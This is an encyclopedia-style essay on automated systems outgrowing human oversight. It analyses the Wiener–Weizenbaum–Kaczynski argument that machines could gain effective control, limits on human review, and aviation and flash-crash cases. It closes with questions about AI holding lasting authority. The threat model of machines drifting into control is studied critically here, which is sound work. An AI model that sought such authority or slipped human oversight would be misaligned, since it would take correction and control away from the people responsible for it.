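# Automated systems that outgrow human management, and whether advanced AI should run them

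## The argument that machines will become too complex to manage and too necessary to switch off

Automation is the use of machines to do work, and increasingly to make decisions, in place of people. It usually happens gradually. An airline, a stock exchange, a power company or a benefits office gives one task to a machine, finds that the machine does it faster or more cheaply, and then gives it another. Each step is a delegation, in which people let a machine make a defined class of decisions but keep the power to change or withdraw the arrangement. How useful that power is depends on oversight capacity, the number of a system's consequential decisions that people can check, understand and correct in the time available.

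For more than sixty years, writers on technology have warned that machines will outgrow people's capacity to oversee them, and that by then society will depend on the machines too heavily to turn them off. Advances in AI have given this argument new material and raised a question that the older writers mostly did not address: whether AI at or above human level should receive lasting authority over an institution or a whole society. Such a handover would go well beyond delegation, and people in the AI industry argued about it openly in 2026. A related worry, gradual disempowerment, is that people will lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. Both debates rely on the older argument.

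### From Wiener to Kaczynski

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made an early and careful version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that people cannot always interfere with a machine they have built. He accepted that they may, in principle, come to understand every element of it sooner or later, but the machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. By then it is too late for criticism to correct anything, just as a driver may see a wall but brake too late to avoid it.

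Wiener also had some modest evidence. IBM's checkers program learned by going back over past games and adjusting the weight it gave to various features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer. Wiener argued that this kind of learning leaves a machine's designer and operator without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. People could still switch off the checkers program, but Wiener's point was that they also need to know when to switch a machine off. He compared people who lack that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work well but who cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are.

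Dependence plays almost no part in Wiener's paper. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), added it in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), which quoted Wiener's warning and declared that the situation had arrived. His examples were military and management programs that teams had patched together over many years. Most of the original programmers had moved on by the time the systems came into use, so no person or small team understood them any longer. As a result, the systems made decisions by criteria that nobody could state, and any substantial change was likely to stop them working altogether. Weizenbaum also cited the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but nobody could alter much or get rid of, because too many people had come to depend on them.

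Weizenbaum generalized the point in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that Carr reprinted in *Eliza's World* (2008), Weizenbaum wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so enmeshed in a structure that nobody can take it out "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this was virtually a tautology, but he also made a bolder historical claim. He argued that American government and business had not needed the computer to survive the post-war decades, but embraced it so eagerly that society soon did need it, at least to survive in the form the computer had helped to give it.

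The best-known version of the argument is a passage in the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, whose 17-year bombing campaign killed three people and wounded many others. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published the manifesto under duress. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Although one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of his, Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted the passage at length and admitted to seeing some merit in the reasoning.

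Kaczynski began by supposing that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. Either the machines would then make their own decisions or people would keep control of them. In the first case, he predicted that people would drift into letting machines make more and more decisions simply because the results were better, without a revolt by the machines or a deliberate surrender by people. Eventually the decisions that kept the system running would be too complex for people to make intelligently, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people kept control, Kaczynski expected a tiny elite to hold it over a mass of people whose work nobody needed.

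### The argument in premises

Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether the reasoning holds, and Wiener and Weizenbaum had published its main parts decades earlier. Set out in steps, the drift argument runs as follows:

1. For some class of decisions, machines give better results than people.
2. Where machines give better results, people let them make more of the decisions.
3. As this goes on, the system grows more complex, until people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running.
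4. By then people depend on the system so heavily that switching it off would be ruinous.
5. People who can neither make a system's decisions nor switch it off have no practical choice but to accept what it decides.
6. Therefore the machines are in effective control.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and each may be true of one system and false of another. Supporting premise 1 requires a track record and a standard of "better", on which a system's owners and the people subject to it may disagree. Premise 2 is a claim about incentives and is usually plausible, though law or public distrust can hold automation back for a long time.

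Premise 3 could mean that people cannot make the decisions themselves, or that they cannot judge or correct them. The argument needs the second condition, which is much stronger. A hospital board cannot operate on anyone, but it can notice that one surgeon's patients die more often than they should, and suspend the surgeon. Premise 4 depends on whether there is a tested way to keep the service going when its automation fails or is switched off, and on how much has to go off at once. Kaczynski wrote of "the machines" as though they had a single switch. Shutting down all the computers in a country would certainly kill people, but if staff remember how to draw up a rota, shutting down one hospital's scheduling software for a week would mean longer queues.

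Premise 5 is the weak part of the argument because it presents only two options, accepting everything or switching everything off, when there are many between them. People can narrow a machine's tasks, slow it down, run a rival system beside it, change its goal, or replace it one part at a time. Weizenbaum's patchworks are the hard case, since these intermediate options had closed too. But that finding was about particular systems and how people had built them, and it does not follow from complexity alone.

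Kaczynski's wording also shifts from possibility to certainty. He wrote that the critical stage *may* arrive, and then that at that stage the machines *will* be in control. The passage supports only the conditional claim that if a system reaches that stage, its decisions stand. Kaczynski did not estimate how likely this is or how long it would take. The passage fails as a proof of where society is heading, but it is much more useful as a list of things to find out about a given system.

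Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, raised a different objection in a reply to Carr. He replaced the word "computer" with "printing" in Weizenbaum's passage about indispensable computers and found that it read just as well. Society cannot do without printing or writing either, and in Kelly's view it is better off with them. Kelly is right that dependence alone is no reason for alarm, but his substitution works only because the passage is about premise 4, and a printing press does not choose what it prints. Weizenbaum had drawn this contrast himself. His father used to invoke the ultimate authority with the words "it is written", and Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine an author and disagree. Dependence becomes a problem of control when people have also lost the means of checking what they depend on.

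The "effective control" in the argument's conclusion is different from legal authority. Whoever has legal authority has the right to decide and must answer for the result, while effective control belongs to whoever, or whatever, determines what happens. Wiener gave the example of a clever Greek slave who must often have run the household of his duller Roman master, even though the master still owned him. Weizenbaum similarly described policy makers who believed that they were framing and answering the questions, while they relied on programs they did not understand and no longer felt answerable for the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. The conclusion can therefore be true of an office where every rule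 gives the decision to a human. Even a system with no aims of its own is in effective control if people can do nothing except follow it.

### Speed, volume and comprehension

Premise 3 treats three different limits on oversight capacity as one. Speed is the limit when a person could judge a decision, but it takes effect before they finish. Volume is the limit when each decision would wait long enough for review, but there are too many for the available people to review. Comprehension is the limit when a person cannot tell a good decision from a bad one, even with a single case and plenty of time.

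The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem does not solve another. Adding reviewers helps when there are too many decisions to review, but not when none of the reviewers understands the decision. A better explanation does not help if it comes after the trade has gone through or the circuit has tripped.

*Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013) retells the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's account of a false alarm in 1960, when human oversight worked within all three limits. On 5 October, the American early-warning system for ballistic missiles reported launches from Siberia, at an alarm level that meant 99.9% certainty. The deputy commander, Slemon, reasoned that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the United Nations in New York. He also knew that the system had been operating for only four days. The radars had picked up the moon rising over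 Norway. Nobody in the command post understood the fault at the time, but they didn't need to, because they had only one alarm to assess, some minutes to think about it, and evidence from outside the machine.

Whether a machine is too fast to manage depends on how quickly the people watching it learn what they need to know, so even a slow machine can be too fast. Wiener imagined an automatic bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner. Anyone could count the bottles as they came off the line, but information about the market arrived more slowly, and the owner learned from the heap of unsold bottles that production should have stopped six months earlier.

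Comprehension is harder to define. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, pointed out that whether a system is comprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. A reservation clerk may find an airline's system perfectly clear while the analysts who have to modify it cannot understand it. Rosenberg worried about the people who have to use a system's output. They can either redo the work themselves or accept the answer, and since redoing the work defeats the purpose of the system, they come to trust it without justification.

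Weizenbaum held that even huge computer systems can be comprehensible if they are models of very robust theories, a remark that *The Limits of Computation* reproduces from Rosenberg's thesis. The 1972 article had already given two examples, the chemistry program Dendral and the mathematics program Mathlab. Programming errors aside, someone who rejects an answer from Mathlab must be disputing a specific piece of mathematics, which they can look up.

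In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) thought the danger lay largely with the managers. Buchanan held that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them, and that designers can help by writing programs that display their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. Buchanan conceded that programs were not easy to understand. The advice is sensible, but it makes understanding a program the individual manager's duty and does not address the case in which a competent manager tries to understand it and cannot.

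Volume is the easiest limit to quantify. Suppose an agency's software makes one million decisions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking a day's decisions would take 50,000 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day checking can cover 120 cases, so the agency would need about 8,300 reviewers, not counting supervisors, holiday cover or staff to correct mistakes. Few agencies would pay for that, since it would cancel much of the saving that led them to automate, so they are more likely to check a sample. A 1% sample is 10,000 cases a day, which about 83 reviewers can handle.

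Now suppose that a certain error affects one decision in 10,000, scattered at random. The software makes about 100 such errors a day, and the sample contains one of them on average. The chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. On more than one day in three, then, the reviewers find nothing because no error has reached their desks. Over three days the chance rises to 95%, by which time the software has made some 300 errors and about 297 of them have gone past unseen. Oddly enough, the figure of 300 does not depend on how rare the error is. With a 1% sample it always takes about 300 errors to give a 95% chance that reviewers have come across even one. A rarer error only spreads the 300 over a longer time. At one decision in a million, that is most of a year.

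Sampling can therefore help considerably with faults that repeat. It gives an estimate of the error rate, and it can reveal a rule that fails for one kind of applicant, so that someone can fix it. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight, in which a person stops or changes a single output before it does harm. Sampling cannot protect an individual applicant in the 99% of cases that are not sampled, or prevent an error so serious that it must not happen even once.

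The 63% figure is also a best case, because it assumes that the reviewers recognise the error whenever they see it. If they recognise it half the time, the daily chance of catching an error falls to 39%. There is some reason to expect lapses, because each of the 83 reviewers would see a genuine case of this error only about once in 83 working days, and would have no reason to disagree with the machine about it the rest of the time.

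### Ashby, Perrow and Bainbridge

The mismatch between a reviewer and a million decisions is an instance of the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, stated in the 1950s. "Variety" means the number of possible states or actions. Suppose a system can suffer 12 kinds of disturbance, its controller has three responses, and under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the controller cannot confine the outcomes to fewer than 12 ÷ 3 = 4 kinds. To hold the outcome to a single acceptable kind, it needs 12 responses. An overseer with only a stop button has two responses, letting the system run or stopping it, whatever has gone wrong.

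The law requires overseers to handle only the disturbances that affect something people care about. Overseers can also add to their own variety with instruments, staff or other machines, although a second machine that checks the first will itself need checking. Or they can reduce the system's variety by restricting what it may do. Software that can refund a customer up to fifty dollars needs much less oversight than software that can move any sum anywhere.

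In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow explained why some systems have serious accidents even when everyone running them is competent. These systems combine two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, which means that these effects spread too quickly for anyone to diagnose a fault in time. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff have time to sort out problems. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, so people know what to do when it stops. In a system with both properties, small failures will occasionally combine into a large one. Perrow called such accidents normal because they result from the system's design.

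Anyone who hopes to manage the problem by reorganising faces a dilemma. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires immediate responses that have been planned and drilled in advance. Operators therefore reach the limits of comprehension and speed described above at the same time, and relieving one makes the other worse. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) applies the idea to AI in critical infrastructure, where a small failure can spread far beyond where it began because so many other services depend on electricity and communications.

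*Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), examines what happens to the operators of automated systems. It focuses on industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, and leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. The operator's remaining jobs are usually to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.

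Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may in effect have become an inexperienced one. This deskilling matters most when an operator has to intervene, because the machine is then probably doing something unusual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time. Bainbridge added that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have.

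Watching an automated system is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The reviewers in the sampling example have a more active task than watching for rare signals, so the half-hour figure does not directly apply to them. An automatic alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

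The deeper difficulty is that the operator is given what Bainbridge called an impossible task. A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow the calculation in real time and can judge only in a general way whether the result looks acceptable. If real checking is essential, the computer has to work by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even where that is less efficient. Under premise 2, people have a motive to avoid that loss of efficiency. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may also need the most spending on human training.

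Researchers have kept returning to the paper. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reassessed its ironies for a society that had by then become highly dependent on complex systems. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extended the argument to the field's own standard remedies, including training, procedures and more automation, and argued that a remedy can enlarge the problem it was meant to reduce.

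### Human in, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators usually describe oversight by the person's role in the machine's actions. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it acts without routine human involvement, within limits people set beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen add a fourth arrangement, human in command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which a matter must come back to them.

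They match these arrangements to tasks. The machine alone balances loads on a power grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow. Predictive maintenance suits a human on the loop. Restoring service after a failure calls for human approval in advance, because a mistake could do serious harm. A large crisis calls for people in command. A single utility may use all four arrangements at once.

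These names describe how oversight is supposed to work, but each arrangement can fail in practice. People who must approve actions in advance start approving by reflex when the queue grows too long. Supervision fails when the system acts too fast for a person to follow, and boredom undermines it well before then. Both arrangements fail when the person no longer understands the system. Gaube and colleagues write that, to intervene, an overseer needs both the understanding to see that action is needed and the causal power to take it.

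Taking people out of the loop can, however, be the responsible choice. Bainbridge held that failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the plant should not be built. With an automatic response, people exercise their judgement earlier, when they set the limits and the goal. Wiener likewise warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be quite sure that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want.

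Who should hold authority over an automated system depends partly on which limit it has reached: speed, volume or comprehension. If speed is the only problem, people can keep authority by deciding in advance what the machine may do. If people can't understand the machine's decisions, their right to overrule it may be of little use until someone finds another way to test those decisions. Where people do keep control, it still matters which people, since in Kaczynski's other scenario control belongs to a tiny elite.

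## Aircraft: when pilots must obey the machine and when they must overrule it

Late on the evening of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. A machine in each cockpit had detected the danger and worked out an escape. The Boeing's crew obeyed their machine, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed an air traffic controller who told them to do the opposite of what theirs advised. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision second by second.

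### How TCAS resolves a conflict

The machine was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply and reads its altitude from the reply itself. It uses successive replies to estimate how fast the two aircraft are closing, and every second it recalculates the time until their closest approach.

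If they are going to pass too close at cruising altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds ahead, which tells the crew to look out for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Over Überlingen this second alert came when the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which left

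7.11 ÷ 710 × 3,600 ≈ 36 seconds.

The computer projects both a climb and a descent and compares the vertical gap each would produce, giving priority to a manoeuvre that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude. The two computers coordinate their choices by radio, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet that night, but the Boeing's reported altitude was 25 or 50 feet lower, so TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The manoeuvre is gentle, but the calculation is based on the pilot starting it within five seconds.

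### The last minute over Überlingen

One controller in Zurich was handling both flights. His colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was working at two desks with separate radio frequencies, and maintenance had disabled his screen's conflict warning and the main telephone lines. The backup telephone also failed while he was trying to arrange a delayed Airbus's landing. Controllers in Karlsruhe could see the conflict developing and tried eleven times to call him.

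| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft start descending. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction and gives the wrong position for the Boeing. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster, and its captain complies. |
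| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no duties on that flight twice pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The first time, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Following the controller was an understandable mistake, since he had a radar screen and had just told them about the same traffic. But his information was older than that of TCAS. His screen refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision.

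TCAS could have reversed its instructions once it was clear that the Tupolev was not climbing. To prevent it from reversing too often, the version on board did so only if the aircraft that had been higher was now more than 100 feet below the other. The two aircraft were less than 100 feet apart vertically as they descended, so they never met this condition. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helps to test the TCAS logic, records that a significant change to the reversal rules was proposed in 2004 after European observations. Version 7.1 later added logic for this kind of "vertical chase", according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

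### Making the machine's instruction binding

The rules in force that night were inconsistent about whether pilots had to follow TCAS. Guidance from 1997, which ICAO (2002) quoted in a letter to governments, said that a pilot who received conflicting instructions should follow TCAS. (ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, is the United Nations agency for air transport.) But ICAO's operating procedures also left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, yet it described air traffic control and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against collision. FlightGlobal's conclusion that both crews had followed their own countries' procedures is only partly right for the Tupolev's crew, because their manual supported either choice.

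The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and manoeuvred against TCAS. About 100 people were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) identified the factors common to both events and set out stronger procedures. Its amended text requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over it.

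Controllers must also defer to TCAS. Once a pilot reports that TCAS has ordered a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance. *ACAS Regulation and Procedures* reproduces a European rule that requires the crew to return to that clearance promptly when the conflict is over.

For about half a minute, pilots follow TCAS's instructions. This is defensible because the task is narrow. TCAS uses a few measurements to select from a short list of vertical manoeuvres, so engineers can simulate encounters designed to find where the logic fails. There is also no time for discussion. The controller's first instruction to the Tupolev took almost eight of the 43 seconds left before the collision. Finally, TCAS's authority ends when the conflict does, and normal arrangements resume.

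Another reason is that the two instructions form a single plan. A pilot who departs from one half of it cannot know what the other pilot will do, so even a sensible choice may be fatal. The BFU accepted the principle that pilots should make the final decision, but observed that they have no better basis for it than TCAS can give them.

Giving the machine legal priority has not made pilots follow it reliably. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, examined 1,176 resolution advisories from a year of radar data. Pilots followed between 38% and 55% of them correctly, depending on the method and on when the response was measured. For plain "climb" and "descend" instructions, the figure never exceeded 33%. Many of the other pilots moved in the right direction but too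 weakly, and by the more forgiving method only about 5% did the opposite. Radar times responses imprecisely, and the study did not collect the pilots' reasons.

Part of the explanation may be that advisories are rare. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 initial advisories, or one in roughly 7,000 hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years. Airbus has responded by offering an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre while the pilot supervises.

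### The 737 MAX: a narrow task and a false reading

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed that a narrow task and a short time limit are not enough to justify delegating the task to a machine. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

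On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches on his control column, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the tail.

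Boeing had told airlines about that remedy before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. The crew switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

Indonesia's accident investigators, in their final report on Lion Air (2019), criticised the reliance on a single sensor, the missing information for pilots and Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had simulated an unwanted MCAS movement, but not the sensor failure that would cause one. In a real failure, the crew also faced a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude at the same time. Ethiopian investigators also blamed MCAS in their final report, but their American and French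 counterparts objected that it included too little about the crew's actions.

TCAS is vulnerable too, because an aircraft carries only one TCAS computer. But if that computer fails silently, the aircraft flies on under air traffic control, whereas a false reading made MCAS push an otherwise sound aircraft towards the ground. The repaired MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each event and never moves the tail so far that pilots cannot counter it with the control column. These changes made it practical for pilots to overrule MCAS, which they could previously do mainly in theory.

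### Air France 447: when the automation hands back control

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. At 35,000 feet, according to Flying magazine, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disengaged. The computers also dropped the protection that normally stops an A330 from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

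The copilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, then fell for more than three minutes into the sea, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's accident investigators. Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew may have thought the warning was false, or that the aircraft was shaking because it was flying too fast.

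The warning's design made matters worse. When the measured speed fell very low, the computer treated the sensor data as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct action, could therefore set it off again. The industry already knew about the icing. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France had begun replacing the tubes, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had decided not to make the change compulsory.

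The automation disengaged, and these pilots had to fly an aircraft that was initially under control and needed little more than a steady attitude and thrust. Bainbridge had described this situation, in which an operator takes over rarely and at the worst time. The MCAS crews, by contrast, had to overrule a machine that was doing the wrong thing.

### Measured effects on skill and attention

Experiments support part of the worry about deskilling. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator, with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without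 a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

An earlier study by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) measured how well 66 airline pilots flew by hand and found that this was related to how much they had done so recently. Together the two studies suggest that hand-flying practice is useful but addresses only part of the problem. The Air France crew, for example, most needed to recognise what was happening.

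The classic experiment on complacency is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Volunteers who were not pilots performed two manual tasks in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines for faults and sometimes missed one. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all of them. Complacency therefore seems to depend heavily on workload and on whether people have a reason to keep checking. Real cockpit systems fail far less often than the one in the experiment, which presumably makes them harder to monitor.

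### Fewer pilots, busier controllers

Airlines still fly large passenger jets with at least two pilots. Manufacturers have been interested in letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, and eventually in having only one pilot on board. Research for EASA, published in 2025, concluded that in current cockpits, flights with one pilot at the controls could not be shown to be as safe as flights with two. It identified problems with fatigue, detecting that a lone pilot is incapacitated, and losing the second pilot's cross-checks. Pilots' unions in Europe and North America oppose the idea on similar grounds.

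The Überlingen collision is evidence for both sides. The Boeing's copilot had left his seat for the lavatory 12 seconds before the first alert. The captain, alone at the controls, followed TCAS correctly but did not report the descent until 23 seconds after the instruction, partly because the frequency was busy and partly because he was doing two people's work. The controller missed the report.

Automation has gone further for emergencies in which no pilot may be able to fly. Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, can choose an airport, radio controllers and land if the pilot is incapacitated. Its first complete use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when it landed a twin-engined King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The aircraft's operator said the two pilots on board were conscious and chose to leave Autoland engaged.

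In air traffic control, software predicts conflicts, warns of them and passes messages, but controllers still decide how to keep aircraft apart. Some of the gaps exposed at Überlingen have narrowed. In 2002 controllers relied on pilots to tell them about a TCAS instruction. Many aircraft now transmit it automatically to ground stations, which is how Michalski and Drozdowski obtained their data. A US government programme announced in 2025 is replacing old radars, radios and telecommunications lines, but it doesn't change the controller's role.

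On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. One controller was handling both helicopters and airport traffic. The jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, alerted the crew to traffic but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because it suppresses these instructions near the ground, where following them could cause a crash. This limit is sensible, but it meant that preventing a collision at that altitude depended on people who were busy.

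### Who should have the last word

Aviation gives people the last word on some kinds of decision and machines the last word on others, and this works best when everyone involved knows in advance which is which. At Überlingen, it would probably have been safer for both crews to follow TCAS, or for both to ignore it, than for only one to follow it. The aircraft would have separated if both crews had followed it. If both had ignored it, the Tupolev would have descended below the Boeing, which would have stayed level.

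Authority should go to whichever person or system has fresher information and enough time to use it, provided that someone has tested what happens when that information is wrong. Pilots should therefore have followed TCAS rather than a controller whose screen lagged by several seconds. By the same rule, MCAS should not have had authority over pilots who could see that the nose was dropping. The right to overrule a system is also of little use to pilots who don't know the system exists, can't recognise its failure or haven't practised the response.

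General-purpose AI lacks much of what made the TCAS rule testable. Engineers can describe an encounter between two aircraft with a few numbers, simulate many such encounters, and measure success by how far apart the aircraft pass. An AI agent that manages a department or advises a minister faces an open-ended range of situations, and people may disagree about whether it did well. Its developer may also replace the model within months, before anyone has gathered a record comparable to nine million flight hours. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later.

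Methods of accident investigation may only partly transfer to AI. A crash is obvious, and the wreckage usually contains recorders. At Überlingen, investigators read a damaged TCAS memory chip bit by bit and could explain why the logic had not reversed its instructions. AI systems can keep fuller logs than any aircraft of that period, but a complete log of what a model wrote is not an explanation of why it wrote it. Many slightly bad decisions may also do harm without ever causing an event that prompts an investigation.

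## Stock markets: trading faster than people can react

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, without any news that could explain it. Exchanges record orders and trades to the millisecond, so investigators of a market crash often have fuller evidence than investigators of a plane crash. Yet more than fifteen years later, they still disagree about what caused this one. Markets are tightly coupled, so a sale on one exchange can move prices on the others within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to intervene by hand.

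### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated jointly with the regulator for shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their account, published in September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, begins with one large sale.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The regulators noted that an earlier sale of this size, which the company made partly by hand and partly with programs that considered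 price and time, had taken more than five hours.

Pacing a sale by volume is meant to keep a big seller from overwhelming a quiet market, but it works only if high volume means many people want to buy. On 6 May, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try never to hold much. They bought some of the fund's contracts and then rapidly traded contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

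This kind of trading can make a program that follows volume sell faster. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the program therefore aims to sell 9,000 in the next. If trading firms then pass the same contracts around twice as fast, the program aims to sell 18,000, even though no new investors have arrived to buy them.

Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which pushed share prices down too. Between 2:41 and 2:45:28, broad share indices dropped 5–6%, to 9–10% below their opening level. By then, buy orders waiting in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, then climbed, and by 3:08 it was nearly back where it had been.

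Individual shares took longer to settle. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, but there is no similar way to undo an aviation accident.

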